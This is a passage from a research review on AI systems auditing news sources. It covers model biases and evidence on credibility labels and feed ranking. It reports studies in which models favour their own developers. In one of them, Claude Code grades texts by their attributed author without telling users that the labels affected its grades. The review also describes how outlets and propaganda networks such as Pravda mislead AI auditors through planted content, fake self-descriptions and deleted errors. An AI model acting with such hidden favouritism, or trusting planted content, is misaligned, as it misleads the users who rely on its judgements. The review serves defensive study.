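Yang and Menczer told the models to return −1 for a site they knew nothing about. Among models from the same company, the larger ones returned −1 more often, while the smaller ones tended to make more obvious mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund.

The problem also affects outlets that are famous in their own country. In *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, Prama and Islam (2025) asked nine models about Bangladesh's 20 most popular news outlets. Larger models often declined to rate the outlets because they lacked information, and smaller ones were more likely to make things up.

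Declining to rate an outlet can put it at a disadvantage. Suppose a feed promotes only outlets that an auditor has rated as reliable. The auditor can rate 95% of outlets in English and 40% in Bengali, and in both languages it wrongly flags as unreliable 10% of the reliable outlets it rates. Of 100 reliable outlets in each language, about 86 English ones qualify for promotion but only 36 Bengali ones. A test for error asymmetry that counted only rated outlets would miss this gap, because the error rates are equal. An auditor should publish the share of outlets it cannot rate, by language and country.

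Liao and Cao found nearly the same ranking when they translated their articles and questions into Chinese and Spanish. This is reassuring only for outlets such as The New York Times, which people write about in many languages. It is weak evidence about a regional newspaper that only its own readers discuss.

The language of a question can matter more for political subjects. *Do language models favor their home countries?* compared how four models rated world leaders. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the other models did, especially in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. But DeepSeek still rated Emmanuel Macron above Xi, and the French model Mistral did not rate Macron higher than the others did, so models do not simply favour their own country. Governments can also influence the judging model directly. *Political censorship in large language models originating from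 China* explains that China requires companies to restrict politically sensitive content in their models. An auditor built on such a model might be unable to assess reporting on the subjects where the state's version most needs checking.

All the models that Schuster and colleagues tested tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. This would put new outlets, which have no reputation yet, at a disadvantage. Age had an inconsistent effect. Khan and colleagues found that models often treated "established in" a given year differently from the equivalent number of years.

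### Stories about the model's own maker

AI companies are now a major subject of news, and an auditor may have to judge reporting on the company that built its model. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested how models handle bad news about their makers. They asked 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 negative stories about those companies, using 25 differently worded requests, and scored how favourable each answer was to the company in the story. Every model discussed every company's stories, which matters because one company's scandals may be milder than another's.

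Finke and Casper found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI favoured their own companies more than their treatment of other companies would predict. They found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. On a scale where 0 means no favouritism and 1 means entirely favourable answers about the maker and entirely unfavourable ones about every other company, xAI's models scored 0.15. This average effect is modest, and a reader would be unlikely to notice it in a single answer. The researchers could not tell whether the companies intended it.

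A second experiment is closer to an auditor's work. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents a spreadsheet of texts to grade. One model had written all the texts, but the spreadsheet attributed them to different models. Anthropic's Claude Code gave higher grades to texts attributed to an Anthropic model than to those attributed to an OpenAI model. OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two sets of texts. The agents mostly gave users no sign that the labels had affected the grades, so an auditor's explanations would not reliably reveal this kind of bias. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

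Neither study tested ratings of news outlets. If the same favouritism affects them, a newspaper that investigates an AI company could get a lower rating from that company's model, and the effect would be hard to distinguish from a real difference in accuracy. An auditor can easily reduce the risk by using another company's model to judge any story about the developer and any outlet that is suing it or selling it articles.

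### What the remedies achieve

Good evidence supports hiding the writer's name from the model that judges a statement. In Germani and Spitale's study, the four models agreed more than 90% of the time when they did not know who had written a statement, and much less when they did. This difference shows that the names were causing much of the disagreement. The models could still be wrong when they agree, since they could share a bias against certain arguments.

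A model needs an outlet's name to look up who owns it, but an auditor can have one model investigate the owner and another check claims and framing in articles with the outlet's name removed. The second model may still recognise a well-known story, and a web search for a sentence from the article will usually bring up the publisher. Dai and colleagues found that models struggle to infer an outlet's politics from its text, which suggests that removing the name would still hide much of the evidence of those politics.

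There is less evidence that fixed criteria reduce bias. Germani and Spitale, in advice published by the German science news service idw, recommend scoring a text separately on evidence, logic, clarity and counter-arguments, but they did not test this. The criteria that Mujahid and colleagues took from professional fact-checkers made a model agree more with Media Bias/Fact Check, which would not help if those ratings were themselves slanted. Khan and colleagues told their models that a good article is "well-written, informative, and unbiased", but the outlets' names still affected the choices, so criteria this vague are not enough. A more specific criterion, such as "links to the document it describes", leaves a model less room to rely on an outlet's reputation.

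Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. If each model's errors have the same spread, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of r, then averaging k models gives

spread of average error = spread of one model's errors × √(r + (1 − r)/k)

Averaging the judgements of five models reduces the spread of the error by 55% if the models' errors are unrelated, but by only 8% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. It doesn't remove a political lean that all five share. The models in Yang and Menczer's test seem to have shared many of their errors. Using models from different developers is more promising against favouritism towards a developer, because each model would favour a different company.

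Yang and Menczer also averaged the ratings one model gave as a Democrat, an Independent and a Republican. The average was usually more accurate than the Democratic or Republican ratings alone, but it differed only marginally from the Independent ratings, which took a third as much computation.

A swap test measures a particular auditor's bias. The auditor rates the same article several times under different outlets' names, and its operator counts how often the verdict changes. If the auditor compares two articles, the operator should also reverse their order. *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* (Brucks and Toubia, 2025) found that the order and labels of the options affected the answers of GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and that telling the models the order was random did not fix this. Running every comparison in both orders doubles the computation,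 but an operator could do it on a random sample and publish the results.

The operator can test for bias against an article's content by changing the people in the story. If an article reports that a Labour councillor hid a payment from a builder, a second version can give the same facts about a Conservative, and the model should give both the same rating. Changing the outlet's name does not reveal this kind of bias.

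## How sources can adapt to or deceive the auditor

A judging model's biases would distort its ratings even if no source tried to influence them. But once ratings affect an outlet's readership or income, the outlet has a reason to try. An auditor that reads the open web also takes much of its evidence from pages that anyone can write.

### What can mislead an auditor

The simplest way for a source to deceive an auditor is to describe itself falsely. The Foundation to Battle Injustice presents itself as a charity that exposes discrimination and censorship. But according to *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026), Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Russian paramilitary group Wagner, founded it in 2021, and both the EU and the US have sanctioned it. An auditor that believed its "About" page would describe it as a human rights group.

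Other sources imitate outlets that people already trust. Lee (2026) reported in *Russia Takes Aim at Armenia* that in one week of May 2026, a pro-Kremlin campaign spread 31 false claims about Armenia's prime minister, each made to look like the work of a well-known news outlet. An auditor that failed to spot the imitation could both trust the forgery and count it against the real outlet.

A group of sites can also repeat one another so that a single source looks like many, the same copying problem that misleads truth discovery. Some text is meant only for machines. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) mentions fake listings on online marketplaces that warn human buyers away and exist to trick automated ones. An outlet can also delete its old mistakes before an auditor reads them.

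### Improving, cheating and playing safe

Suppose the Calder Ferry Courier wants a better rating after its audit, which found 9 errors in 40 claims about the warehouse park. It could check the developer's figures before printing them and disclose its director's link to the developer. It could also delete the articles that contain the errors, or stop covering the park. Each option would lower its measured error rate towards the 3% of its other coverage, but only the first would help readers. A fair test of any such change is whether it would still help readers if nobody were rating the outlet.

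A source can greatly lower its measured error rate by deleting false articles if a careless auditor reads only the live site. Suppose a site has published 400 articles, of which 24 (6%) contain a false claim, and it quietly deletes 18 of those 24. The auditor will find 6 bad articles in the remaining 382, or 1.6%. If the site had openly corrected the 18 instead, an auditor that counts corrected errors would still report 6%, so the site would get a better rating by hiding its mistakes than by admitting them.

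A source can also earn a good record in order to misuse it. A site that publishes 2,000 accurate football results and then five false stories just before an election has an error rate of 0.25%. Schlichtkrull describes fraudsters who build up a reputation for honesty until they are ready to take the money, and suggests that software should estimate the risk of trusting a source. Rating the site separately by topic would also prevent its football results from raising the rating of its election stories.

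A source can also adapt by making only cautious claims, which is harder to object to. A newspaper that reports a £20,000 payment from a builder to the mayor might be wrong, but if it reports only "questions about the mayor's finances", a checker can mark almost nothing as false. An auditor could expose this by reporting how many claims were too vague to check, but it can't assume that caution is evasive, because an outlet may have become more cautious by no longer printing rumours, which is an improvement.

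### The Pravda network

The best-documented attempt to influence what AI systems find is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that started in April 2022. It only republishes material from Russian state media, officials and influencers, in dozens of languages, and it produced about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Hardly anyone reads them, and one of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded that the network was probably meant for machines. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with a story so that language models learn or retrieve it.

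*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), a NewsGuard report from March 2025 that the AI Incident Database reprints in full, describes a test of whether leading chatbots repeat the network's false claims. NewsGuard put 15 of these claims to each of ten chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 responses, about 34% repeated the claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither. When asked why President Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's app Truth Social, six of the ten chatbots gave reasons for the ban, although there had been none.

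The 33% figure counts every response that repeated a claim the network had spread, even if the response urged caution or the chatbot found the claim elsewhere. Only 56 responses, or 12%, linked to the network's articles. A third of the prompts were written as if by a user who wanted misinformation, though NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi told the German broadcaster DW that the neutral questions produced misinformation too. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem. When it released the audit, it launched a service to protect language models from foreign influence operations.

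Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran an independent test in April 2025 and got a very different result (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025). They gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, four times each in Manchester and four in Bern. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, three covered widely debunked claims, and five covered details too obscure for anyone to have debunked.

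| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responses | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated or supported the false claim | 34% | 5% |
| Linked to the Pravda network | 12% | 8% |

The two tests differ much more in how often chatbots accepted the claims than in how often they linked to the network. Most of the links in the second test came from Copilot, usually in answers that questioned the claim. But of the 30 answers that linked to the network without supporting the claim, only one identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. About a third treated the sites as one side of conflicting reports.

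Alyukov and colleagues think that "data voids", subjects on which little reliable material exists, explain the links better than grooming does. Of the 34 answers with links, 14 were responses to NewsGuard's prompts and 20 to prompts about details found only in Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. None were responses to prompts about the widely debunked claims. If the network had changed what models say in general, its sites should have turned up across all kinds of questions.

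This is good evidence against the more alarming accounts, although 13 prompts cover few subjects. It is less reassuring for an auditor, which would spend much of its time on new claims and little-known sites, where reliable coverage is thinnest. A newly invented story always falls into a data void because nobody else has written about it, so a network can create the gap that it then fills. Alyukov and colleagues accept that some voids may be artificial.

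Later studies haven't settled how large the problem is. In *GEO for Geopolitics*, a 2026 report for the British think tank Demos, Miller, Perry and Devine tested five models with questions based on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice. One claim was that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers into meat products. Of 3,000 responses, 16.6% endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate, 30.9% discussed the subject without warning about the source, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims. OpenAI replied that its model in the test had since been retired and had never been part of the public version of ChatGPT.

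The same researchers argue that the foundation's material was deliberately prepared for AI systems. According to Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, part of their evidence is that 98% of the pages they examined let AI crawlers copy text without limit. That is weak evidence of intent, since a site whose owners never thought about crawlers may do the same. The flyingpenguin blog post *Haversack of RAG* objects that the study shows only that chatbots sometimes go along with leading questions. Better evidence of intent comes from leaked documents, described in The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation*, that set out a plan to shape what AI systems will later "know" about the war in Ukraine. Measurements of how well such plans work have so far depended heavily on which questions the researchers ask.

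### How often chat assistants cite poor sources

*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, October 2025) reports a broader test that covered ordinary misinformation as well as Russian propaganda. The researchers took 100 claims, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local affairs in various countries. They put each claim to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat in six wordings, half written as if from a user who wanted to check the claim and half as if from one who already believed it. They then looked up the sites the assistants cited, mainly in Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings.

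| Assistant | Low-credibility citations, all topics | Low-credibility citations, war in Ukraine | Conversations citing a disinformation site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 2.3% | 4.6% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 15% |
| Perplexity | 0.7% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 1.1% | 1.9% | 4% |

Rates of 1% or 2% still matter when a model cites many sources. GPT-5 cited about 20 in each conversation, so roughly one conversation in seven included a disinformation site. When Qwen Chat cited any low-credibility source, about 60% of the factual statements in that answer relied on such sources. GPT-4o cited low-credibility sources more often for users who believed the claim (2.7%) than for those checking it (1.8%), so an auditor should phrase its searches neutrally.

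About three-quarters of the roughly 130 disinformation citations on Ukraine led to Russian propaganda outlets, including the Pravda network. Some of these citations may have been harmless, since the Russian foreign ministry's site was among the most cited, and it is a proper source for what the ministry claims. But the true share of bad sources could also be higher, because the researchers left unrated sites out of the percentages. A new site that imitates a newspaper, for example, has no rating.

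GPT-5's rate of low-credibility citations fell from 2.2% to 0.4% when it automatically switched to a slower "thinking" mode. It switched in only 58 of 600 conversations, and because these weren't picked at random, their questions may also have differed from the rest.

### Attacks by content

Security researchers have mostly studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an AI agent obeys them. Schlichtkrull argues that attackers can do without instructions by leaving false, biased or incomplete information for the agent to find, which Schlichtkrull calls an attack by content.

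A source can deceive an agent without hiding commands in its text. Suppose an agent looking for a cheap flight reads that a seller charges £100 and refunds 90% after three days. The agent should take the offer if it is honest, but the agent's user loses the money if it is a lie. The wording is the same in both cases, and software that scans for hidden commands will find nothing. The agent can tell whether the offer is honest only by checking elsewhere for other buyers' experiences and for who the seller is.

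This is why Schlichtkrull proposes source criticism as a defence. An agent would follow the usual steps of automated fact-checking, but also examine the source and explain its decision to its user.

Schlichtkrull wrote 60 scenarios on subjects from medicine to charity appeals, each with a misleading document, and asked 19 models whether to include the document in a summary for a user. The models then got each document again with a sentence refuting it, a critical background check on its source, or both.

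| What the model received | Average share of documents passed on | Range across the 19 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Document only | 89% | 62% to 98% |
| With a refutation | 39% | 3% to 77% |
| With a background check | 15% | 0% to 50% |
| With both | 5% | 0% to 32% |

The background check worked better than the refutation for every model. Larger models were not reliably better at this than smaller ones from the same company. Fake charities were the most successful attack, and more than 99% of those documents got through when the models had no help. They are also hard to check because people want to give right after a disaster, before reliable information about a new charity exists.

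These results show that models can use a good warning, but not that they can write one. Schlichtkrull supplied accurate, relevant warnings, whereas the models that Nichols and colleagues tested recovered less than a third of the facts in human-written checks. All 60 of Schlichtkrull's documents were misleading, so a model that rejected every document with a critical note attached would have scored perfectly. A real auditor also has to accept honest sources that someone has smeared. Schlichtkrull adds that the best fact-checking systems of the time got only 60% to 65% of real claims right, and that attackers can plant false evidence where those systems search.

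### Countermeasures

Saving a dated copy of every page is the most direct answer to deletion. Nichols and colleagues note that teams in fact-checking competitions found stored evidence useful partly because web pages disappear. The auditor should make its own copies, since public archives have gaps. It also has to visit often, because if it visits once a day at a random time, it has a one-in-four chance of catching a false story that stays up for six hours.

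An auditor that has copies of the articles can count a deleted falsehood as an uncorrected error, so deleting it no longer has an advantage over correcting it. The auditor still needs to find out why a page disappeared, since a court may have ordered its removal, an editor may have wanted to protect a child's name, or a redesign may have broken the link. A redesign would affect accurate and inaccurate articles alike, so it is unlikely to explain the invented example, in which 18 of 24 false articles vanished and none of the 376 accurate ones did.

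Independent corroboration protects against networks of sites if the auditor counts only the sources that obtained a fact for themselves. Respected sites can pass on a network's material. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* traced the network's articles into Wikipedia, so a Wikipedia page and a Pravda page may amount to one source. If no independent evidence turns up, a model may still pick a side. Schuster and colleagues added the option "can't be answered" to their test with conflicting tables, where it was the right choice. Llama 3.1 8B gave it a probability of about 2%, though Qwen2.5 32B gave it roughly half.

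An auditor can check for common ownership and count a network of sites as a single source, but ownership records are often incomplete. Viginum, a French government agency, traced the Pravda network to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea, but it first identified the network in February 2024, nearly two years after the network launched. An auditor can act sooner by treating sites that keep publishing the same text as one source, whoever owns them. It shouldn't lower their ratings for that alone, because honest newspapers also print identical reports from news agencies.

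Blocking known deceptive sources is easy and helps a little. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) excluded the Pravda network and sites under EU sanctions from its model's training text. But NewsGuard points out that the network keeps adding new domains and that the same claims remain available from the Russian outlets it copies. An auditor also can't block these sites completely, because it has to read them to report on them.

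Human reviewers can take the cases where the evidence conflicts and a mistake would be serious. They need the saved pages and ownership records too, because people are no better than chance at spotting a lie from its wording, according to research that Schlichtkrull cites. Sources can also waste reviewers' time. Alyukov and colleagues describe a Russian campaign, Operation Overload, that flooded analysts with requests to debunk false stories. An auditor that sent every complaint to a person would be vulnerable to the same tactic, so it makes sense to ask anyone who disputes a rating to identify a specific error and provide a document that shows it.

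## Whether source audits change what people read and believe

An auditor that no source could deceive would still achieve little if readers ignored it. The case for audits as a counter to engagement-optimised recommendation depends on four premises:

1. Ranking by predicted engagement gives people worse sources or worse content than they would otherwise see.
2. People would choose better sources if they knew more about them.
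3. Audits give people that knowledge.
4. The effect survives when millions of people use the audits in everyday life.

The argument needs all four, although audits could still help individual readers even if engagement ranking did no harm.

### What engagement ranking promotes

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 US users with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

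They judged the algorithm's tweets to be angrier by 0.47 standard deviations, and more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, both by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. This is good evidence that the ranking favoured angry content beyond what users had chosen through the accounts they followed. But an angry tweet can be true, and the researchers didn't measure whether the tweets were accurate or came from reliable sources.

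*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) looked at sources in an experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. For some of these users, a browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds.

| Posts from | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
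| News outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The algorithm mostly replaced news with entertainment and activism, not with worse news. An earlier audit of the same platform, *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), found that the algorithmic feed contained less news than the chronological one, but of higher quality. Reliability ratings for news outlets can't help readers much if the feed seldom shows them any news.

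Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, analysed more than 10 million posts on seven platforms. When the same user shared links to both higher- and lower-quality news, the lower-quality links attracted more engagement, even on left-leaning platforms. Software that predicts engagement could easily learn to favour such links.

How an engagement-ranked feed treats poor sources depends heavily on adjustments that the platform adds and can remove at any time. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) tracked 40 news organisations and found that reactions to their posts fell by 78% in those years, with low-quality sources losing the most. When Facebook reversed the changes in 2025, reactions to news rose again, especially to low-quality news.

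In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, people who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed shifted towards conservative views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations. Moving the other way had no detectable effect. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election had also found no political effect from switching the algorithm off. One likely reason is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still saw after leaving the algorithmic feed. The two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may also have differed in other ways. If the first explanation is right, an audit would help more before someone follows an account than afterwards.

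### What people say they want

Milli and colleagues also asked users, for each tweet they had read, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Users rated the algorithm's tweets very slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. So there is some demand for better political content than engagement ranking provides.

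The researchers then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets that the user most wanted to see, out of about 20. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. The chosen feed was more pleasant, but not necessarily more reliable. With only about 20 tweets to choose from, users may also have had few civil ones from their opponents.

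People also tend to choose auditors they expect to agree with. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 293 Americans chose between two fact-checking chatbots. Each was described only by a list of outlets it might consult, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other. About 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot, and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

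### Labels in the browser

The best test of source labels is a field experiment from 2020, reported in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022). The researchers paid a randomly chosen group of Americans to install NewsGuard's browser extension, which put a green shield beside reliable sources and a red one beside unreliable sources in search results, in social media feeds and on the sites themselves. Readers could click a shield for details. The labels were active for three to four weeks, and the researchers surveyed 3,337 people and recorded the browsing of 968 of them.

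On average, the labels had no detectable effect on what people read, how much they trusted the media, or whether they believed false stories about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The study was large enough to rule out all but very small average effects.

One reason is that most people's news diets had little room to improve. The average NewsGuard score of the news people read was 87.6 out of 100. More than 65% of those whose browsing the researchers recorded had not visited any unreliable news sites in the weeks before the experiment, so a red shield was unlikely to change which sites they visited.

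However, among the tenth of participants who had been reading the least reliable news, the average score of what they read rose by 5.4% while the labels were available and by 8.6% in the two weeks after NewsGuard started charging for the extension and the free labels stopped. They may have learned which sites to avoid. An improvement of that size in a tenth of the population would raise the overall average by only about half a percent, which could easily be too small to detect.

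But this group had only about 97 people, and the researchers hadn't planned to analyse it separately. They found no similar improvement among older people, Republicans or people with weak digital skills, groups that are also more likely to read unreliable news. The result justifies a larger experiment on heavy readers of unreliable news, but it isn't strong evidence that labels work for them.

### Advice from AI

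An AI system can explain its verdict and answer questions, which might persuade readers more than a label with only a colour and a score. Most experiments on this have tested fact-checks of single claims rather than audits of sources.

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, a study that the journal PNAS published in 2024, showed 40 political headlines to 2,159 Americans. Half of the headlines were true. The researchers measured discernment:

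discernment = share of true headlines believed − share of false headlines believed

Someone who believes 60% of the true headlines and 30% of the false ones has a discernment of 30 percentage points. Fact-checks by people raised discernment by 18 points. Fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5 lowered it by 4.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines. It called three of the 20 true headlines true and four false, and was unsure about the other 13. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalysed the data, put ChatGPT's accuracy at 52%, counting "unsure" as wrong. Participants who saw ChatGPT's verdicts were almost 13 points less likely to believe the four true headlines it had called false. They were also 9 points more likely to believe the two false headlines it was unsure about, apparently because they took "unsure" as a sign that a story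 might well be true.

Newer models with web search judge headlines more accurately. He and colleagues built chatbots with GPT 5.1 and a search tool, and instructed them to cite professional fact-checkers where possible. In two experiments with 705 people in total, the chatbots gave the right verdict on 80% to 91% of headlines, depending on the chatbot and on whether the headline was true. Participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5 before and after talking to a chatbot.

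| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, assigned chatbots | Change in trust, chosen chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True, and the chatbot said so | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False, and the chatbot said so | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True, but the chatbot called it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, but the chatbot called it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered trust about as much as a right verdict raised it. With assigned chatbots, the changes were 0.96 and 0.93 points, so a checker that called 90% of true headlines true and 10% false would raise trust in them by about 0.74 points on average (0.9 × 0.93 − 0.1 × 0.96). Some models tested by Loru and colleagues misjudged about a third of reliable outlets. If the checker called that share of true headlines false, the average gain would fall to 0.30 points, and readers who got the wrong verdicts would trust those headlines less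 than they would without a checker.

The chatbots' perceived politics made surprisingly little difference. People changed their minds even when they thought the chatbot leaned the other way, though somewhat less when it confirmed a true headline that was unfavorable to their own side.

These results probably overstate how well the chatbots perform. All the false headlines came from fact-checking sites, so the chatbots could often find and repeat a professional's verdict. No such verdict exists for a new claim or an obscure outlet. In 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact questioned Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT about claims just before publishing its own articles on them. It found multiple errors, especially on breaking news. Some models wrongly placed footage in Iran or Israel, or treated a fake council poster as official.

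People already ask AI systems for this kind of advice. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. According to Indicator, a publication about online deception, "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on the platform. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time.

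In a separate experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that these AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do. Democrats and Republicans reacted differently to verdicts they knew came from Grok, but not to those they knew came from Perplexity. A well-known brand with a political reputation may therefore divide readers more than the unnamed chatbots in He and colleagues' study did.

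None of these experiments shows that people would use a background check on an outlet to judge its articles better. Schlichtkrull's experiments with 11 researchers came closer, but they measured how hard the decision felt and which answers people preferred.

### Changing the order of the feed

A platform can change what people see without asking them to read a label or a report. The largest independent test of this is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), in which 9,386 Americans installed a browser extension that could reorder, add and remove posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. For up to six months around the 2024 presidential election, the extension showed each person either the platforms' normal feeds or one of five alternatives.

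One alternative, called "Add News", was close to what a source auditor might do. It inserted posts from 95 news outlets that experts considered credible, matched them to each user's interests, and limited news to 15% of the feed. It had three notable results:

- Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by 0.044 standard deviations.
- Users' knowledge of the news did not measurably improve.
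- Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.068 standard deviations.

The most important result for source audits is that people saw more reliable news for months and apparently knew no more about current events. They may have scrolled past it, or read about the same events on their phones, where the extension didn't work.

The experiment's results on platform use are more encouraging. Across the five alternative rankings, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Changes this small suggest that a platform could alter its ranking without losing much of its audience, though a company with billions of users would care about even small losses.

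Other experiments have ranked posts by tone. In a 2025 study in Science, which Stray and colleagues compare with their own, Piccardi and colleagues used an extension to move posts that expressed partisan hostility up or down on X. After users had seen fewer such posts for ten days, the gap between their feelings about the two parties had narrowed by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The five alternatives by Stray and colleagues had an average effect of 1.5 points. These effects are small but similar, which makes it less likely that either is a fluke. However, they concern hostility, and a feed with fewer hostile posts could still be full of unreliable sources.

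The position of news in the feed seems to matter, as well as the amount. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) simulated a social media platform with AI agents in place of users. Moving two news posts near the top of the feed had the largest effect on how much the agents engaged with news. AI agents may not react as people do, so this result is mainly useful for deciding what to test on real users.

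### Adding reliability to the score

A platform that wanted to use source audits could add a reliability rating to the engagement score it already calculates:

combined score = engagement score + weight × reliability rating

The weight determines how much engagement the platform will give up for reliability. Bayiz, Amini and Topcu (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection*, explain why a simple sum of engagement value and credibility is enough when both are known for every post. Whatever the weight, no other order of the same posts could give users more credibility without losing engagement value.

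In the invented feed from the start of this report, the careful report had an engagement score of 0.25 and the inflammatory post 0.63. Suppose the auditor gives the report's publisher a rating of 0.9 and the post's author 0.3. The report comes first if

0.25 + 0.9 × weight > 0.63 + 0.3 × weight

which is true for any weight above 0.38 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.63. The last column shows what happens if the auditor mistakenly rates the report's publisher 0.7.

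| Weight | Inflammatory post | Careful report, rated 0.9 | Careful report, wrongly rated 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 1.15 | 0.95 |

At a weight of 0.7, the report ranks first with the correct rating and second with the wrong one. The platform could make up for the mistake by raising the weight above 0.95. But if the auditor rated both sources 0.3, no weight would put the report first. If it rated the report's publisher lower than the post's author, raising the weight would push the report further behind.

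A high weight also makes small rating errors more likely to change how posts from good sources rank. Suppose two equally careful newspapers have posts with engagement scores of 0.25 and 0.20, and the auditor rates the first newspaper 0.8 and the second 0.9. At a weight of 0.4, the first newspaper's post ranks higher, by 0.57 to 0.56. At a weight of 1, the second newspaper's post ranks higher, by 1.10 to 1.05, because of an error in the ratings. A platform should therefore choose the weight partly based on its auditor's accuracy.

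A browser extension can't use this formula because it doesn't have access to the platform's scores. Bayiz and colleagues designed a method that needs only the original order of the posts. It moves credible posts up while trying to keep the total number of places moved small. To estimate credibility, it combines votes from X's Community Notes with a verdict from GPT-4o, which first searches for news articles. The AI's verdict counts as a fixed number of votes, so people outweigh it once enough of them have voted. The researchers tested the method on stored posts from X, so they couldn't measure whether it would change what users read.

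### A label, a chosen feed or a default

The three ways of delivering an audit differ most in how many people they reach and in what readers can do about a mistake.

| Delivery | Whom it affects | What happens when a rating is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label | People who notice it and take it seriously | Readers can still open the article and judge for themselves |
| Feed that users select | People who look for it and keep using it | Readers may miss the outlet, but they can switch back |
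| Platform default | Nearly everyone on the platform | The outlet loses readers, most of whom don't know why |

Most people don't change a default. When Gauthier and colleagues recruited their participants, 76% were using X's default algorithmic feed, although the chronological feed was one tab away. Tools that people have to install reach fewer still. In the study by Stray and colleagues, 17,095 people installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey.

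Small effects on everyone can add up to more than large effects on a few. Suppose a platform has a million users who each read ten articles a month from unreliable sources. If 5% of them use a label that halves the number they read, the total falls by 250,000 articles a month. A default setting that leads every user to read one fewer cuts the total by a million, but it would also expose every user to the auditor's mistakes.

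Optional tools also tend to reach the wrong people. DeVerna and colleagues let some participants choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact-check of each headline. Half of them opened it for nearly every headline, and the other half seldom did. The people who opened a fact-check were also more likely to believe headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false. This doesn't prove that the fact-checks misled them, since people may have opened them mainly for headlines they already found believable. But it suggests that offering people a fact-check doesn't mean they will act on it.

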